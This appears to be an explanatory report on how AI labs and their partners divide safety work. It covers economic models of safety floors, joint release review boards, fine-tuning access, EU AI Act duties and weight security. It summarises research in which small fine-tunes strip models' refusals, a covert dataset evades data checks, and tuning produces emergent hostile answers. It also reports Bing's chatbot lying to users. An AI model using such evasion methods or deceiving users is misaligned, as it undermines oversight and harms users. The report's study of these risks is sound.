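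The last row has the highest joint profit in the example. Without rules, both companies do too little, as under a mutual veto, because each gets only half of what its work brings in. Both would gain from promising to do more, but the developer knows that the adapter, which moves last, would break the promise. Floors on both make the promise credible. This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, if it also binds their partner.

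Laufer and colleagues prove that under every fixed split in which both companies get some revenue, at least one weak floor on the adapter backfires. The range of such floors widens as the developer's share grows. In the example, it starts at 1.75 if the developer takes a quarter of the revenue and at about 1.26 if it takes three-quarters. They prove the same result in a fuller version of the model, where the companies also invest in performance, for cases in which the market already leads both companies to invest in both safety and performance.

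In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the effect to a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but sets no requirements for their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their checks because they know the restaurants will inspect the ingredients. Laufer also says the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

### Bargaining over the split

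The example splits revenue equally, but the paper also lets the companies bargain over the split after they learn the rules and before either invests. With a floor of 1.6, the developer has a reason to withdraw only if its share is above 40%, so companies that wanted the highest joint profit would cut the developer's share to about 40%. Final safety would stay at 2, and joint profit would fall only from 6 to 5.92.

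A safety floor can backfire even when the companies bargain over the revenue split. In one example from Laufer and colleagues, revenue is 1 per unit and the adapter faces a floor of 0.49. The companies agree to give the developer about 88% of the revenue, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, a drop of 2% compared with 20% in the fixed-split example. The researchers also simulated 49,686 games under three bargaining rules and found some backfiring under each. If the companies in the fixed-split example instead choose the split with the highest joint profit, only floors between about 1.76 and 2 backfire, and safety falls by at most 12%. Backfiring is mainly a danger when an old revenue split stays in force after the safety rules change.

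### One provider and several competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result with a model that has one provider and several competing firms. The provider first invests in safety, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm adds its own safety work, and the firms compete for customers. In one example, several travel agencies use the same AI model for customer service. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider bears none of this loss directly.

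Tsoy measures safety work by the number of training examples a company collects. If the provider collects n and a firm collects k, the firm's effective total is k + n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful for the firm's own task. Accident costs fall as this total rises, but each additional example reduces them by less. Each firm therefore has a target total that does not depend on what the provider does, and it collects enough examples to make up the difference between n^ρ and that target.

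Suppose that five firms each have a target of 100, that ρ is 0.5, and that the provider collects 900 examples. Those are worth 30 of its own examples to each firm, so each collects another 70. If the provider collected only 400, each firm would collect 80 and still reach 100. A floor of 80 on each firm's total changes nothing, since the total is already 100. A floor of 120 makes each firm collect 90, while the provider still collects 900. Tsoy proves that no floor on the firms reduces the provider's investment, so these floors do not backfire.

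Competition raises the firms' targets. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, but the rivals' losses cancel part of that gain for the industry. With five firms and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cut in one firm's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry. If accident costs halve when the effective total doubles, the firms' target is then about 50% above the level that would maximise industry profit.

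That is a low standard for safety, however. When Tsoy adds consumers' benefit from cheaper products, the same five firms set their safety target about 3% too low. This measure still leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy considers only in an extension. More competitors can also lower the target, because each firm sells less and has less to gain from avoiding accidents.

The provider tends to invest too little because its work lowers every firm's costs, but it collects only part of those savings through fees. This is a form of hold-up, since the provider has already spent the money when it bargains. With equal bargaining power and subscription fees, a provider that collects 900 examples would have needed to collect 3,600 to maximise industry profit. Each firm would then have needed 40 examples of its own instead of 70. The firms would be willing to pay for this as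 a group, but each bargains alone. Final safety is 100 in both cases, but the industry spends more when five firms separately do work that the provider could have done once.

### Why the models disagree

The two models differ on how the downstream company responds when the developer does less safety work. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, an adapter that faces no safety floor adds the same amount of safety however much the developer does. The developer loses revenue if it cuts its own work, unless a floor makes the adapter compensate. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms compensate even without a floor, so a weak floor gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back.

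When the parties agree on payment also matters. In the worked example, the floor reduces the adapter's profit from 3 to 0.64, but the developer bears none of that loss because its share was settled in advance. Tsoy's provider, by contrast, bargains after it has invested. If it leaves more work to the firms, they gain less from using the model and pay less for it.

Changing only the payment prevents backfiring in the worked example. Suppose the adapter keeps all the revenue and pays the developer a lump sum. They bargain over this sum once the developer has finished, and it gives each of them half the remaining gain. The adapter now receives the full 4 per unit and adds 2. If the developer supplies 1, final safety is 3, the gain is 12 − 4 = 8, and the developer gets 4 for work that cost it 1. If it supplies nothing, the gain is 4 and it gets only 2, so it supplies 1, with or without a floor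 of 1.6 on the adapter. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's stylised costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. However, this variant prevents backfiring with the same costs and a single adapter, so competition is not essential.

Real contracts probably include both kinds of payment. Anthropic's enterprise customers mostly pay by usage, which resembles Tsoy's fees, while a lab and a cloud company that share revenue under a long agreement are closer to Laufer and colleagues' case. Tsoy's result also requires customers to notice when a provider has done less safety work and to pay less for it. An integrator that cannot see how thoroughly a lab tested its model has little basis for asking for a discount.

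### What neither model covers

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. Laufer and colleagues combine every kind of harm into one safety score that customers pay for. Neither model is much use for analyzing a danger that falls mainly on people outside the transaction, such as an AI system helping somebody make a weapon.

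In both models, the downstream company can only add safety, but in practice it can also remove it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes research in which fine-tuning undid a model's safety training fairly cheaply while leaving most of its capabilities intact, and warns that a company can do this by accident. A minimum safety requirement for the developer does not prohibit an adapter from undoing the developer's work, so adapters that can do so need a separate rule against it.

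The models also treat the two companies' work as at least partly interchangeable, so an adapter that receives nothing from the developer can still reach 1.6 if it spends enough. But Laufer points out that a company making software for doctors cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the base model. If only the developer can fix a flaw, the adapter cannot make up for the developer's withdrawal, and the loss of safety could be larger than in the example. Neither model includes a cloud company between the two, and neither paper tests its predictions on data from real companies.

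### Contracts that load the duties on one side

A contract, like a law, can set minimum safety requirements. If a lab's terms require an adapter to test its product and filter harmful requests but don't commit the lab to any testing of its own, only the adapter has a minimum to meet. With a fixed revenue share, the lab may then do less. The obvious remedy is to set a minimum for the lab in the same contract, such as a set of tests that it must complete before each release. Laufer and colleagues note that the minimum requirements they study can be read as contract terms, and that such terms can leave both companies better off than a simple revenue share.

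In the worked example, a lab that could set the adapter's floor by itself would choose 4.5 rather than 1.6. It would supply 1.5 itself and leave the adapter to add the other 3 at zero profit. Safety would be higher than in any row of the table, but only if somebody could enforce such a demanding duty. Courts can enforce duties that are easy to verify, such as having a filter or keeping a log, but many integrators would meet those anyway. One-sided duties in real contracts are therefore likely to be the weak kind that can backfire.

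In an extension to the main model, Tsoy finds that dividing existing accident costs differently between the lab and the integrator changes neither safety nor profits, because the lab passes its share on through higher fees. But in that extension the companies bargain over the integrator's safety work together with the fee, so the contract settles how much the integrator will do. If a court could not verify that work, the lab could charge for the risk but could not make the integrator reduce it, and the division of accident costs would affect how much safety work each company does.

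## Approving a release: joint review boards

A contract can require a lab to complete certain tests before each release, but someone must still judge the results and decide whether to release the model. When a partner will sell the model or build it into a product, the two companies can divide that decision in four ways.

The lab may decide alone whether to release a model. OpenAI has a safety panel led by Zico Kolter, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware to put safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. The promise does not bind the other companies that run OpenAI's models.

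The partner may also decide alone, at least for its own service. In 2025 Microsoft was about to offer Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, when the Grok chatbot posted pro-Hitler messages on X. Microsoft spent July red teaming the model (attacking it to find its weaknesses). According to aggregoctt's *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, one source called early results "very ugly", and Microsoft did not open the model to all its Foundry customers. Microsoft could not control where else xAI offered Grok.

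Under a mutual veto, neither company can release the model without the other's consent. Under a duty to consult, one company must ask the other's opinion but may ignore it. Microsoft's launch of its Bing chatbot in February 2023 illustrates what can happen when a partner can object but not veto, although it is not public whether any contract required Microsoft to consult OpenAI. OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing its GPT-4 model into Bing, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Microsoft launched anyway, and the chatbot insulted and lied to users. Microsoft needed months to make long conversations with it reliable again.

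To compare the four using invented figures, suppose that a lab's review catches 60% of unsafe releases and takes four weeks, while a partner's catches 50% and takes three. Each wrongly rejects 10% of safe releases. The reviews run at the same time, and their mistakes are independent. In the consultation case, the partner decides, and it acts on half of the objections that only the lab raised.

| Who decides | Unsafe releases stopped | Safe releases blocked | Time |
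|---|---|---|---|
| Lab alone | 60% | 10% | 4 weeks |
| Partner alone | 50% | 10% | 3 weeks |
| Partner, after consulting the lab | 65% | 14.5% | 4 weeks |
| Both, each with a veto | 80% | 19% | 4 weeks, plus any time spent on disagreements |

The mutual veto stops the largest share of unsafe releases, 80%, but it also blocks nearly twice as many safe ones as either company would alone, and it weakens both partners' incentive to invest. It takes seven weeks if the reviews run one after the other. If the partner only reads the lab's test results instead of reviewing independently, it will miss whatever the lab missed, and the share of unsafe releases stopped falls to little more than 60%. If the partner skips the joint review for a quarter of its releases and relies on its own check, the share falls to 72.5%.

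### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created the best-known joint review board, the Deployment Safety Board, and set up its processes in 2021, before any law required them to. The fullest public description is in a paper that Microsoft (2023) prepared for the UK AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". That wording implies that the board's remit included Microsoft's use of a model as well as OpenAI's launch.

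The review includes finding out what the model can do. Staff prepare detailed records of how Microsoft and OpenAI identified, measured and managed the risks, drawing on Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience with advanced systems. The records cover adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

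Microsoft then carries out a second review by itself, examining the model inside the finished product, where it can add safeguards and measure their effect. For Bing Chat, the companies red-teamed the model together, and a team of experts tested the application over many rounds before a limited preview. Microsoft also added classifiers, a system prompt and a cap on exchanges per session. The second review can catch problems that appear only in the product, but the company conducting it also wants to release that product.

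In its account of the board, Microsoft does not name the members or give a voting rule, thresholds or a penalty for skipping a review. It calls the procedure a review but does not say whether either company can block a release. Press accounts consistently treat the board's approval as a requirement, so the natural reading is that each company has a veto, but this is an inference. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post that lists public references to the board, calls the details "opaque".

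The name "Deployment Safety Board" is also ambiguous. Microsoft has its own board by that name, which must approve any AI model the company publishes, according to an employee quoted by The Information and relayed in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers Without Adequate Safety*. In April 2024, a Microsoft research group in Beijing published a model called WizardLM-2 without that step and removed it hours later, explaining that it had "accidentally missed" the testing. Some reports about OpenAI describe the deployment safety board as the lab's internal body. They may mean the joint board, or there may be more than one board.

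### The test in India

In 2022, some people in India used a chatbot that Microsoft was testing in its Bing search engine. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* found in February 2023 that one of them had reported on a Microsoft forum that it called her "irrelevant and doomed". Another wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative on the forum was not sure whether the complaint concerned Bing at all. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, first said there had been no negative feedback of this kind and later conceded that the team had missed some cases. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020, but that did not establish which model the complaints were about.

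In a June 2024 New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval for the test. Some OpenAI employees believed the test had used GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

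Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied this. He said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's published reply defended its safety record in general terms and did not mention India. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the India allegation was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it. That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. But Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2023 paper, which dated the joint board's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed. The board may have changed its name or form in between.

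Further accounts have mostly supported Kokotajlo. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. An independent director of OpenAI learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. It identified the director as Tasha McCauley and reported that OpenAI had advised against the test, according to the summary in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

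Madhyamam reports that Microsoft has reversed its position and confirmed that it tested GPT-4 in India. The newspaper dates the reversal to after the New Yorker article, though it may have come earlier. The admission makes it nearly certain that the test took place, but it does not cover the missing approval. The evidence for that comes from former OpenAI insiders and documents that journalists saw.

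It is less clear what OpenAI knew. Madhyamam writes that OpenAI advised against the test, but also that its leadership was not told at the time. Perhaps only junior staff knew, or the advice was the later warning about Bing's public launch. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on the Wall Street Journal's account, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Altman "allowed" the test.

It is also unclear which version of GPT-4 the Indian users used. A commenter on the forum post about the partnership noted that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that OpenAI then spent six months fine-tuning it with human feedback. The commenter guessed from Bing's odd, repetitive replies that Microsoft had taken the August version and tuned it separately. If so, the model in India lacked most of OpenAI's safety training, and reviewers of OpenAI's finished version would have learned little about it.

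### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The second known dispute arose inside OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal described a screenshot, apparently from the Slack messages of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. In it, Altman wrote that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, did not need the joint board's review. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's top lawyer denied saying this. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, was collecting such evidence against Altman, much of it from Murati's Slack. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025, he confirmed sending OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo that included screenshots.

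Murati gave a similar account under oath in a video deposition shown in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Altman had told her, wrongly, that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Peters reports in *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety* that Murati answered "No" when asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth. Neither report names the model, but it is probably the same incident as the GPT-4 Turbo story, because the people, the department and the claim all match. Sworn testimony is better evidence than a screenshot described in a newspaper, but it does not establish whether the rules required a review.

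It is also unclear whether the review happened. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure the model went through the board anyway. Mowshowitz, writing a year earlier, assumed that the review had not happened.

Altman's alleged position was at least arguable under the published description of the board, because capability thresholds trigger a review and an update to a model the board has already reviewed may not cross a new one. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, calls the decision to skip the board "not crazy", but he objects to the alleged lie about the lawyer's opinion. The description also does not say whether a limited trial in one country, such as the Indian test, counts as a "first release". When the trigger is vague, the company that wants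 to launch decides whether the board reviews the release. The partners could close this gap by notifying the board of every new version and every public test, and letting the board choose which ones to examine.

### What the board could enforce

In India, Microsoft was running the chatbot in its own search engine. A few of its teams had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models, according to the Lokmat Times, so OpenAI probably had no technical means of stopping the test. It could complain, sue or hold back later models, but each of those risked a quarrel with the company that supplied its computers and much of its money. Microsoft therefore controlled the test in practice, whatever formal authority the board may have had. The positions were different with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had built and wanted to launch. A joint board could have stopped that release only if somebody at OpenAI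 brought the model to it, as Murati apparently did.

The safety board and a director learned of the Indian test only by chance, the board through complaints of strange behaviour and the director from an employee. This suggests that nobody was checking which models Microsoft was showing to the public. OpenAI's directors also could not rely on management for accurate information. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told them in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

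Outsiders had even less chance of finding out. Kokotajlo's allegation appeared in the press about a year and a half after the test. OpenAI's standard exit papers at the time barred departing employees from criticising the company, at the risk of losing their shares. The NZ Herald reports that Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million. OpenAI has since said it would drop those clauses and release former employees from them. If a rule sent the board's decisions, and any breach, directly to both companies' independent directors, disclosure would depend less on individual employees taking risks to speak out.

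It is unclear whether the board still operates in 2026. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the process to "evolve over time", and the companies have renegotiated their partnership since. The 2026 testimony and the New Yorker's investigation concern events in 2022 and 2023, so they don't show that the board still meets. OpenAI's 2025 promises to the attorneys general concern its own governance. A business that buys an OpenAI model through Microsoft today should not assume that a joint board has approved it.

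### Models that the cloud company did not train

Without a joint board, a partner's check on a lab's model depends on the partner's own safety policy, and such policies tend to be strictest about models the partner trains itself. In its 2023 paper, Microsoft promised to prepare for red teaming by independent experts before it released highly capable models "that may be trained by Microsoft". The promise didn't cover GPT-4, which OpenAI trained, although Microsoft was selling it to businesses around the world.

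Microsoft's other commitments apply to its products regardless of who developed the model. Its internal red team was to test all generative AI products it classed as high risk, and its second safety review covers a model "as deployed in a product". Both would apply to an OpenAI model in Bing or Copilot. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes review and red teaming before deployment, with oversight of "high-impact and higher-risk uses".

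Microsoft reviews a model less when it only hosts it. In 2023, it said that it filtered content on Azure OpenAI, where customers design the final system, and relied on documentation to help them use the models responsibly. It also turned on a safety filter by default for Meta's Llama 2. These measures reduce harm after a model goes on sale, but they do not involve deciding whether to sell it. Microsoft did make such a decision when it red teamed Grok 4, which shows that it can investigate another developer's model thoroughly when it is worried. However, that red teaming followed a public scandal, and Microsoft usually puts OpenAI's new models on its cloud the day they are released.

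Amazon and Google DeepMind wrote their frontier safety frameworks, first published in 2025 and 2024 respectively, mainly for models they develop themselves. Amazon's framework does not by itself require the company to test Claude for dangerous capabilities before offering it on Bedrock. Amazon may do so anyway, or its contract with Anthropic may require it, but customers cannot tell from the framework whether Amazon runs these tests. The lab's own release decision may be the only full safety review a hosted model gets.

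## Rights to hold, modify and withdraw a model

A release review covers one version of a model with one set of safeguards. After release, an integrator can rewrite the model's instructions, a customer may be able to retrain it, and a cloud partner may keep copies in many data centres. The review stays useful only while the model in service resembles the one the reviewers tested. Whether it does depends on what each company may change and whether the lab can see or reverse the changes.

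### Four levels of access

Any integrator can write a system prompt, and deleting it restores the model's usual behaviour. If the lab runs inference, the prompt reaches its servers with every request, so the lab can check it for misuse and close the account. If a cloud company runs inference, the lab usually sees nothing and has to ask the cloud company to intervene.

Integrators on Bedrock can also add Guardrails, a set of filters that AWS manages (AWS, 2026). Claude Fable 5, which AWS began selling in June 2026, comes with Anthropic's own classifiers, which block certain requests about cybersecurity and biology. A customer who wants the same model without those limits needs Claude Mythos 5, which AWS says only a small group of vetted customers can use. An integrator can therefore make the filtering stricter on its own but needs Anthropic's approval to loosen it.

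The lab can also change its filters after release, for all customers at once. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a classifier the company added in late June blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. A safety measure that an integrator never tested can thus suddenly make the integrator's product less useful. AWS advises customers to treat refusals as a normal outcome and write their software to handle them.

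A customer who can fine-tune a model can change its behaviour more deeply. The company that operates the service can screen the training examples, test the tuned version and delete it. If the operator is a cloud company, the lab can do none of this unless its contract allows it, and it may not even know the tuned version exists.

A partner that has the weights can retrain the model, remove its refusals or run it without filters. The lab sees only what the partner reports, and changes the lab makes on its own computers do not affect the partner's copy. Having the weights does not give the partner permission to alter them, but the lab can rely only on its contract to prevent this.

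### How much damage fine-tuning can do

Experiments have shown that very little training can make a model much more likely to answer harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* cites, Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through the company's own interface for less than $0.20. The share of harmful test requests that drew a clearly harmful answer rose from about 2% to almost 90%. Training on a standard set of ordinary, harmless instructions also raised the share, from roughly 5% to roughly 30%.

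Screening the training data does not always keep a tuned model safe. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi and colleagues built a dataset in which no single example looked harmful. The tuned version of GPT-4 then acted on encoded harmful requests 99% of the time, and the researchers' data checks, safety tests and filters did not catch the attack. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The tuned model gave malicious or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

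Labs have since replaced all these models and have had time to improve their checks, so the percentages may not apply to current services. But the customer in these experiments needed only a fine-tuning interface. Customers can therefore learn little from a lab's release review about the safety of a version fine-tuned afterward, and somebody has to test that version again.

### When a modifier takes over legal duties

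The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products with a purpose, and for the general-purpose models inside them. The rules on systems focus on high-risk uses such as recruitment. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties this brings, if it does any of the following:

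- puts its own name or trademark on the system, although the companies may divide the duties differently by contract;
- makes a substantial modification to the system; or
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that its new use is high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change made after the system goes on sale that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. An update that the provider described and assessed in advance does not count.

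The original provider then stops being responsible for that system, but it must still give the new provider the information, technical access and help that the new provider can reasonably expect. It has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which it can do with one sentence in its terms. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each company that supplies a component, including a model, specifying the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. This requirement would give an integrator a legal basis for demanding test results that a lab might prefer to keep private, though the two companies would still have to agree on how much is necessary.

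These rules do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed its high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Until then, an integrator that wants this information has to negotiate for it.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under European Commission guidelines published that July, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. For the most powerful models, this is one-third of 10²⁵ operations, where 10²⁵ is the level above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A company that crosses the threshold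 must document its changes and the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce the risks of the modified one.

Suppose a lab has trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Training this model therefore took about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations, one-third of which is 10²⁵. Each token of further training adds about 1.2 × 10¹² operations.

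| Invented modification | Tokens processed | Operations | Above one-third of the original (10²⁵)? | Above the fallback (3.3 × 10²⁴)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples, used five times | 25,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | No | No |
| Customer-service records, used three times | 300 million | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | No | No |
| A very large medical collection | 3 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| General retraining | 9 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

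The medical modifier becomes a provider only if it cannot find out or estimate how much computation the lab used, so a partner can take on legal duties because the lab kept that figure secret. Very few customers who fine-tune through an interface would come near either threshold, but a large company that holds the weights might.

Training on the ten harmful examples uses about 330 million times less computation than the threshold, yet it removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Computation is a reasonable measure of how much of a new model somebody has built, and therefore of who should document it, but it is a poor measure of lost safety. It also misses scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it act in several steps, which can make the model more capable without any training. Gardhouse et al. similarly criticize the Act as a whole for making two assumptions that don't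 suit AI agents well: that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that each company has a clearly separate role.

Under the two sets of rules, a company could therefore take on all the duties of a high-risk provider just by writing a system prompt that tells a general chatbot to rank job applicants. Yet a company that modifies a model so that it no longer refuses requests, without giving it a high-risk purpose, might take on none of the duties of a model provider.

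### Whom to regulate

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung assume that governments will regulate a model's original developers and ask what to do about everyone who modifies it afterwards. They wrote the paper before the Commission published its guidelines, but after the EU's AI Office had indicated that very few modifiers would be covered.

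A government could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by making them test modified models for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. This puts the duty on the developer that changed the model, and gives the regulator someone to act against when the original developer's precautions fail. But downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations and are spread around the world. Many know too little about the underlying model to find the risks, and the cost of compliance would burden small firms most. The government could limit the rules to the modifiers most likely to create unacceptable risk, although the compute threshold shows how hard it is to choose a good criterion.

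Alternatively, the government could require the original developers to guard against harmful modifications, by building in safeguards or restricting what customers may change. These developers are few and generally have the money and expertise to comply. However, they cannot foresee every modification, and a developer that fears punishment may forbid useful ones. If its safeguards fail, a regulator with powers over only the original developer cannot act against whoever modified the model.

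The lightest option is to clarify how the law on compensation for harm applies to those who modify a model, or to publish voluntary guidance, without adding new regulation. This keeps regulation narrow but may not be enough, especially against someone who deliberately removes safeguards.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for both original and downstream developers and some duties for the original developers, with targeted rules for downstream developers if they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Putting duties on the lab first makes sense when it runs the fine-tuning service and can refuse a suspicious dataset. When a cloud company runs the service, its staff can see the data, and a duty on the lab affects them only through the lab's contract with the cloud company. A regulator would do better to require whichever company operates the service to screen the data. It should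 also keep a minimum standard for the lab, since rules that bind only the downstream company can lead the lab to do less.

### Who can reach weights in a partner's data centre

When a cloud partner runs a model, its machines hold copies of the weights. A few of the partner's engineers may have permission to handle the weights. Many more employees can log in to the machines or physically reach them, and an executive could order somebody to misuse that access. Labs can reduce this risk with confidential inference, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. The hardware receives the decryption key only after a check confirms that it is running approved software.

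Anthropic's promises about protecting model weights have caused a dispute. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In May 2025, Anthropic began applying a stricter standard under the policy, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The standard was meant to make it difficult for a list of attackers, including "corporate espionage teams", to steal the weights. That same month, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. It had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

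Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was breaking this promise. He published it in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude. He reasoned that copies of Claude sit in many ordinary Amazon and Google data centres, so an executive at either company could give its own espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines. A competent team could then extract the weights. Neither company's employees are insiders at Anthropic in the usual sense, so the exclusion would not apply to them.

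Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. When Habryka asked whether the weights would be safe even if a partner's executives supported the theft, Clinton pointed to the footnote on sophisticated insiders. Clinton's colleague Holden Karnofsky also said this threat was outside the policy's scope.

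Much of the argument then concerned who counts as an insider. Karnofsky understood the word to cover people at a partner company with authorised access to the weights, and cited a US government definition of insider threats. He doubted that thousands of people at the partners had such access. Habryka replied that the footnote referred to access to *systems that process* the weights. He estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people might have that access, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky conceded that he did not know why Anthropic had worded it that way. He also had the impression that employees with physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights were within the policy's scope, and that Anthropic was well protected against them.

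They also disagreed about how likely such a theft was. Karnofsky doubted that any of the cloud companies had a team whose job was to steal from partners, and was more worried about terrorists getting the weights. Another critic of Habryka's argument pointed out that the theft would be a crime and could ruin the cloud company's business. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year, and cited Volkswagen's emissions fraud as an example of a large company taking a comparable risk.

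Habryka has the better reading of the 2025 policy. The policy lists "internal employees" separately from corporate espionage teams, and few readers would count an Amazon executive as an Anthropic insider. But Anthropic would have breached the policy only if a partner's staff could extract the weights, and neither side published evidence about that. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's assurances about its partners' security, and the partners have good reasons not to publish the details.

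Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also requires a named officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Its main sections do not specify whether a cloud partner's staff are insiders. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against "opportunistic theft", which is closer to Karnofsky's concern than to Habryka's. It recommends protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access only for models that could automate top-level research. The policy therefore leaves the question that started the dispute unanswered, and a partner's executives appear to be a lower priority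 than the 2025 wording implied.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government forced it to withdraw both. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models, Fortune (2026) reported. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic received it on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

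Anthropic could shut down its own services, but on Bedrock it needed AWS to act. At 9:26 pm Eastern time, four hours and five minutes after the order arrived, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Customers may have lost access somewhat before or after the notice. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* recorded that AWS also added the request to its launch post the same day. Other Claude models stayed available.

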